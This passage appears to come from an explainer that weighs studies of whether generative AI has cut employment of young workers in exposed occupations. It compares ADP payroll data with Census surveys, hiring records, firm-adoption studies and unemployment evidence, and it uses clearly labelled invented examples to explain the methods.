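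Frank and colleagues think the effect of the education adjustment supports their view that the whole job market for new graduates weakened. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the early trends prevent a causal reading, but they think the length of the decline makes lasting changes affecting young workers a more likely explanation than temporary changes. They suggest AI, disrupted schooling and remote work as possible causes.

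## Do other data sources show the same pattern?

Several other sources show young workers' employment falling behind in AI-exposed occupations, but the best comparable survey shows a much smaller gap than ADP's records. Between 2022 and 2024, early-career employment in the most exposed occupations fell behind employment in the least exposed by 13.2 percentage points in the ADP sample. In the American Community Survey, the gap was 2.2 points and could be due to chance. Census Bureau hiring records fit the dashboard's finding better. A study of graduate unemployment in summer 2026 found no clear effect of AI, although unemployment can stay level while employment in exposed occupations falls.

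### How far do ADP's firms resemble the economy?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their sample with the Business Dynamics Statistics, the Census Bureau's annual data on private employers. The ADP sample has more large firms and very few firms with fewer than 10 employees. It also has more manufacturing and wholesale trade, and less retail, hotel and restaurant work, than the economy as a whole. Manufacturing supplies 23.3% of the sample's records, and leisure and hospitality only 3.9%. Highly exposed occupations make up a larger share of the sample than they do of either national household survey.

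ADP's clients may also be unusually successful. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Cajner and co-authors, who found that employers using ADP tend to grow faster than the typical US workplace.

The mix of employers in a sample can distort the gap between more and less exposed young workers only if the gap differs between employers, which it does by a lot. If the gap were 10 points in every industry, a sample with too many factories would still show 10 points.

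### The comparison with the American Community Survey

The American Community Survey covers people at every kind of employer, regardless of who runs the payroll, and is large enough to compare exposure quintiles among young workers. In the monthly Current Population Survey, by contrast, estimates for a single occupation and age group often change by 20% or more from one month to the next.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues averaged ADP's monthly figures to match the annual survey and measured growth from 2022 to 2024 in both sources. The table shows growth in the fifth quintile minus growth in the first, for workers aged 22 to 25.

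| Source | Gap in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| ADP sample | −13.2 | – |
| American Community Survey, all employed | −2.2 | −5.5 to +1.1 |
| Same survey, full-time civilian employees only | −1.9 | −5.9 to +2.0 |

The survey's interval includes zero, so the survey alone doesn't establish that there was a gap. But the interval also excludes 13.2 points by a wide margin, so sampling error can't explain why the two sources differ. ADP's restriction to full-time employees can't explain it either, because applying the same restriction to the survey hardly changes the result.

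Both comparisons start from the 2022 average, and almost all of that year came before ChatGPT's release. Some of the 13.2 points therefore reflects a relative decline that was already under way. The comparison also ends before much of the later widening in the ADP gap, which had reached about 20.5 points by mid-2026.

### Where do the two sources disagree?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the comparison within five broad sectors. The survey columns cover full-time civilian employees, and the gaps are again in percentage points.

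| Sector | Share of young workers, survey | Share of young workers, ADP | Gap, survey | Gap, ADP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | 21.5% | 34.0% | −21.3 | −23.1 |
| Goods production | 19.5% | 22.9% | +5.7 | −3.7 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | 20.8% | 18.1% | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | 24.4% | 15.5% | +24.5 | −7.4 |
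| Leisure and other services | 13.7% | 9.6% | −1.5 | −8.0 |

In professional, information and financial services, estimates from the survey and ADP's records almost agree. The survey's estimate is imprecise, but its interval, from −35.3 to −7.2, excludes zero. The agreement also doesn't depend on the comparison group, since employment of young workers in the sector's most exposed occupations fell by 8.0% in the survey and by 6.1% in ADP's records. This is good evidence that the pattern in office industries isn't limited to ADP's clients.

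The two sources differ most in education, health and public administration. ADP's records show the usual pattern, with exposed young workers doing slightly worse than less exposed ones, while the survey shows them doing far better. The difference between the sources is largest for the least exposed jobs, where employment fell by 11.9% in the survey and grew by 14.6% at ADP's clients. The sources may cover different employers, since public administration makes up only 1.5% of employment in the ADP sample.

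How much of the overall discrepancy comes from ADP having a different mix of industries? A rough answer comes from averaging ADP's five sector gaps with two sets of weights:

With ADP's employment shares: about −12.6 points

With the survey's employment shares: about −10.9 points

By this calculation, the sector mix explains about 2 of the 11 points that separate the sources. Applying the two sets of shares to the survey's sector gaps instead gives 4 to 5 points. Either way, most of the discrepancy comes from different results within the same sector. Education, health and public administration contributes the most. If the survey's gap there had been −7.4, as in ADP, instead of +24.5, its average gap would have been about 8 points more negative (0.244 × 31.9 ≈ 7.8).

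### Did new survey weights hide part of the gap?

Some of the discrepancy may come from a change in the survey. Each respondent has a weight, which is the number of people they represent, and the Census Bureau adjusts the weights to match its population estimates. For 2024 it revised those estimates substantially, mainly because it improved its method for measuring international migration.

The revision had the most effect on people other than the householder, who is the person in whose name the household owns or rents its home. These non-householders make up 73% of young workers in the least exposed quintile and 62% in the most exposed, so a change in their weights has more effect on the measured growth of the least exposed quintile, which is the comparison group.

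Among full-time employees in the least exposed quintile, the number of respondents rose by 4.2% between 2022 and 2024, but estimated employment rose by only 0.1%, so the average weight must have fallen by about 4%. In the most exposed quintile, the average weight fell by less than 2%. The new weights held down measured growth more among less exposed workers, which made the gap look smaller.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues get a gap of 4.2 points, rather than 1.9, when they use counts of respondents instead of weighted totals. In education, health and public administration, the survey's positive gap shrinks from 24.5 to 11.2 points. The Census Bureau advises against comparing population totals across these years when users can compare percentages or rates.

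But unweighted counts aren't necessarily more accurate, because weights also correct for groups that are less likely to respond. About 9 points of the discrepancy remain even without the weights. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the size of the divergence appears specific to the ADP sample, while its direction is consistent with the survey.

They are particularly concerned that young people may have moved to employers outside the sample, such as start-ups. Applications to start businesses have been well above their pre-pandemic level. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite early evidence that start-ups built around AI are leaner and employ more senior people, which would make them unlikely to hire many beginners.

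### Census Bureau hiring records

Government records that match workers to their employers avoid this problem, because they don't depend on which payroll company a firm uses. The Census Bureau working paper *You’re (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) uses one such source, the Quarterly Workforce Indicators. These data don't include occupations, so Tucker ranked combinations of industry and state by AI exposure.

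After statistical adjustment, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed fifth of these combinations fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared. Employment in less exposed industries was stable. As in the ADP data, the main cause was a fall in hiring, which Tucker describes as immediate, sizeable and persistent. Higher exposure was associated with weaker early-career employment in most sectors of the economy, although a few sectors dominate the most exposed group.

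The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but Tucker attributes the recovery to a smaller workforce. For example, if an industry goes from 1,000 young workers and 150 hires a quarter to 880 young workers and 132 hires, its hiring rate is 15% both times, even though it is hiring 12% fewer people.

This is the best outside confirmation of the dashboard's pattern. It also fits the American Community Survey better than the headline numbers suggest, because the survey shows a large gap within office industries. Ranking workers by industry should pick up that gap if those industries are among the most exposed.

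The evidence on cause is mixed. When ChatGPT was released, hiring of young workers, including to replace people who left, fell abruptly relative to hiring of older workers in the same industries. But Tucker also found some signs that trends had shifted around the start of the pandemic, and estimated that interest-rate shocks could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in employment. The immediate drop is also hard to attribute to companies using AI, because few were using it yet.

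### Do firms that adopt AI hire fewer juniors?

A more direct test is to compare firms that use AI with firms that don't. ADP's data don't allow this because the firms are anonymised and researchers can't link them to outside information on AI adoption. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) makes this comparison using LinkedIn profiles and job ads from the data company Revelio Labs. Its May 2026 version covers about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms.

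They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone who puts generative AI into the firm's operations. They searched job ads for keywords, then had a language model check whether each ad was for such a role. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had adopted AI by this definition. These firms were 3.7% of all firms but employed about 16% of the workers.

From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed parallel trends at adopters and other firms. It then began to fall at adopters relative to other firms, and was about 9% lower after six quarters. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015, and that trend did not change.

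Firms that adopted AI could have struggled for unrelated reasons, so Hosseini and Lichtinger also used a triple difference, which compares juniors with seniors at the same firm. The table uses invented growth rates to show how this works.

| | Adopters | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Junior employment | −4% | +3% |
| Senior employment | +8% | +6% |
| Juniors minus seniors | −12 points | −3 points |

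Suppose juniors fell behind seniors by 12 points at firms that adopted AI and by 3 points at other firms. The triple difference is then −9 points. A shock that affects juniors and seniors at a firm equally cancels out. Hosseini and Lichtinger's actual estimate was also a decline of roughly 9% after six quarters.

Other findings are consistent with the dashboard. At firms that adopted AI, junior employment in highly exposed occupations fell by about 7% relative to less exposed ones between late 2022 and early 2025. These firms mostly cut hiring. They also lost fewer juniors than before, but hiring fell by much more.

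Timing is a weakness here too, because the decline began in the first quarter of 2023, before many of the firms classed as adopters had advertised for an integrator. When Hosseini and Lichtinger aligned firms by the date of their first such ad, junior employment began to fall about two quarters later and was 8% lower after eight quarters. This evidence is more persuasive, although the date of an ad only roughly indicates when a firm began using AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that some firms cut hiring early because they expected AI to take over the work. If those firms expected too much of AI, the decline could be temporary.

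Firms whose employees use chatbots without any formal programme count as non-adopters, which probably makes the estimated difference too small. The comparison also can't give a national total, because the difference between the two groups won't equal the change in the economy if adopters win business from competitors or if every firm cuts back in anticipation.

Firms that adopt AI tend to be large, as do the firms in the ADP sample, so AI could be having a bigger effect in that sample than in the country as a whole. The larger gap in the ADP data would then be real but not representative of the whole country.

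### A conflicting result from the same data company

Revelio Labs' monthly *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) uses a similar definition of adoption but shows a different result. In the July edition, junior headcount has grown 6% more at adopters than at other firms since October 2022, and senior headcount has grown 31% more.

In both analyses, junior employment falls behind senior employment at adopters. But relative to other firms, adopters' junior employment fell in one analysis and rose in the other. This may be because adopters were already growing faster before they adopted AI, as Revelio Labs points out. The tracker also includes only firms with at least 20 new US positions in the preceding four years and covers a later period, which may contribute to the difference.

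If Hosseini and Lichtinger are right, young job seekers should expect fewer openings at companies that adopt AI. According to the tracker, however, those companies are still adding juniors faster than other companies are, though much more slowly than they are adding seniors.

### Studies that find little or no effect

Most of the null results concern workers of all ages. The Budget Lab at Yale used the Current Population Survey and found little relationship between AI exposure and changes in total employment, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. In a follow-up, Gimbel, Kendall and Nunn accounted for other differences between more and less exposed occupations and found no relationship. Johnston and Makridis, using US data through 2024, even found that exposure went with rising employment across whole sectors.

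These results don't contradict the dashboard, which also shows only modest differences when it combines all ages. The missing young workers amount to roughly 0.9% of the sample's employment, and a change that small would be hard to detect in a monthly household survey.

Unemployment figures point the same way. SIEPR reports that unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations is rising, but no faster than in the least exposed. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen over three years for young people with and without degrees, and concludes that AI is probably not driving the weakness. It also reports that 85% of young graduates work in occupations with strong employment growth. But an occupation can grow while employing fewer beginners. In the ADP sample, total employment in the most exposed quintile grew by 4% while early-career employment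 fell.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the Current Population Survey to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer enrolled in education. They focused on June, July and August, when new graduates enter the job market and the group's unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year.

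The unemployment rate for recent college graduates was 7.3% in summer 2026, compared with 6.3% in 2022 and 7.8% in 2024, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026). Fairlie and Wu found no statistically significant rise compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate but didn't change the conclusion.

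The study is good evidence against a sudden surge in graduate unemployment in 2026, but weaker evidence against a gradual effect that began earlier. Fairlie and Wu compared 2026 with the four previous summers, and only the summer of 2022 came before ChatGPT's release. If AI had already raised unemployment by 2024, the comparison years would include part of that effect.

### How can unemployment stay flat while exposed employment falls?

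The unemployment rate is the number of people looking for work divided by the number working or looking. It doesn't depend on which jobs people have. Someone who can't get a job as an accountant and works in a shop instead counts as employed, and someone who returns to university usually drops out of the calculation.

In the invented example below, employment in exposed occupations falls by 11%, as it did in the ADP sample's two most exposed quintiles.

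| Young graduates | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Employed in exposed occupations | 600 | 534 |
| Employed in other occupations | 330 | 376 |
| Unemployed | 70 | 70 |
| Returned to full-time study | 0 | 20 |
| Unemployment rate | 7.0% | 7.1% |

Exposed occupations lose 66 jobs, but 46 are gained elsewhere and 20 people go back to university. So the number of unemployed people doesn't change, even though many graduates didn't end up where they had hoped.

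Any effect on unemployment should be small, since total employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2% in ADP's data. If employment fell by the same share nationally and the number of young people in the labour force stayed the same, their unemployment rate would rise by about two points. It would rise by less if some of those without jobs went back to university. The one-point increase among graduates since summer 2022 is consistent with that, but also with an ordinary slowdown in hiring.

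### Evidence from Denmark

If other countries show a similar decline, a cause specific to the United States, such as US tax law, is less likely to explain it. But countries differ in interest rates, schools and labour laws, which can make the results hard to compare.

According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Humlum and Vestergaard found employment patterns by age in Denmark similar to those in the ADP data. But employment changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged employees to use AI. If using AI reduced the need for beginners, firms that encouraged it should have shown larger changes, so this result casts doubt on AI as the cause of the pattern.

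The Danish result could still be consistent with an effect of AI. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is a much smaller step than hiring someone to build AI into the company's systems. Firms might also stop recruiting because they expect AI to improve, whether or not they use it yet. This is hard to test, because the decline would then be the same at adopters and non-adopters.

### Which disagreements are real?

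Many of the studies reach different conclusions because they measure different things. The table shows what each one compares.

| Study | Outcome | Workers | How the study identifies AI exposure or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Employment | Aged 22–25 at ADP's clients | By occupation |
| Tucker | Hiring and employment | Aged 22–24 | By industry and state |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Employment | Junior positions, any age | By whether the firm adopted AI |
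| Fairlie and Wu | Unemployment | Graduates aged 22–25 | By occupation, in part of the analysis |
| Budget Lab at Yale | Employment | All ages | By occupation |

Fairlie and Wu's unemployment results are compatible with the dashboard's employment results, because unemployment can stay level while young people move into less exposed work.

The Yale result differs from the dashboard's main finding mostly because it covers workers of all ages, and a decline confined to a few per cent of workers nearly disappears in that total. Fairlie and Wu focus on graduates, so they also leave out young bank tellers, office clerks and customer service representatives without degrees, a group in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a clear divergence.

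Studies define exposure differently, so they can put the same person in opposite groups. A young accountant at a hospital is highly exposed by occupation but probably much less exposed by industry. Under the adoption measure, the accountant's group depends on whether the hospital has advertised for someone to install AI. The studies may all be accurate even though their numbers differ.

Other disagreements are harder to explain. In education, health and public administration, ADP's records and the American Community Survey show gaps in opposite directions, even though they cover the same ages, years and exposure quintiles. The new survey weights account for less than half of that difference.

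The studies also conflict on whether junior employment falls when firms adopt AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger say it falls relative to other firms. Revelio Labs finds the opposite with a similar measure, and the Danish study finds no connection between junior employment and whether firms encourage AI use.

Studies of job ads conflict in a similar way. Revelio Labs finds that the fall in ads for exposed occupations since late 2022 is heavily concentrated at junior levels. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that junior and senior ads had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022. The different starting dates may explain part of the conflict. Only Revelio Labs' result fits the pattern expected if AI were replacing beginners.
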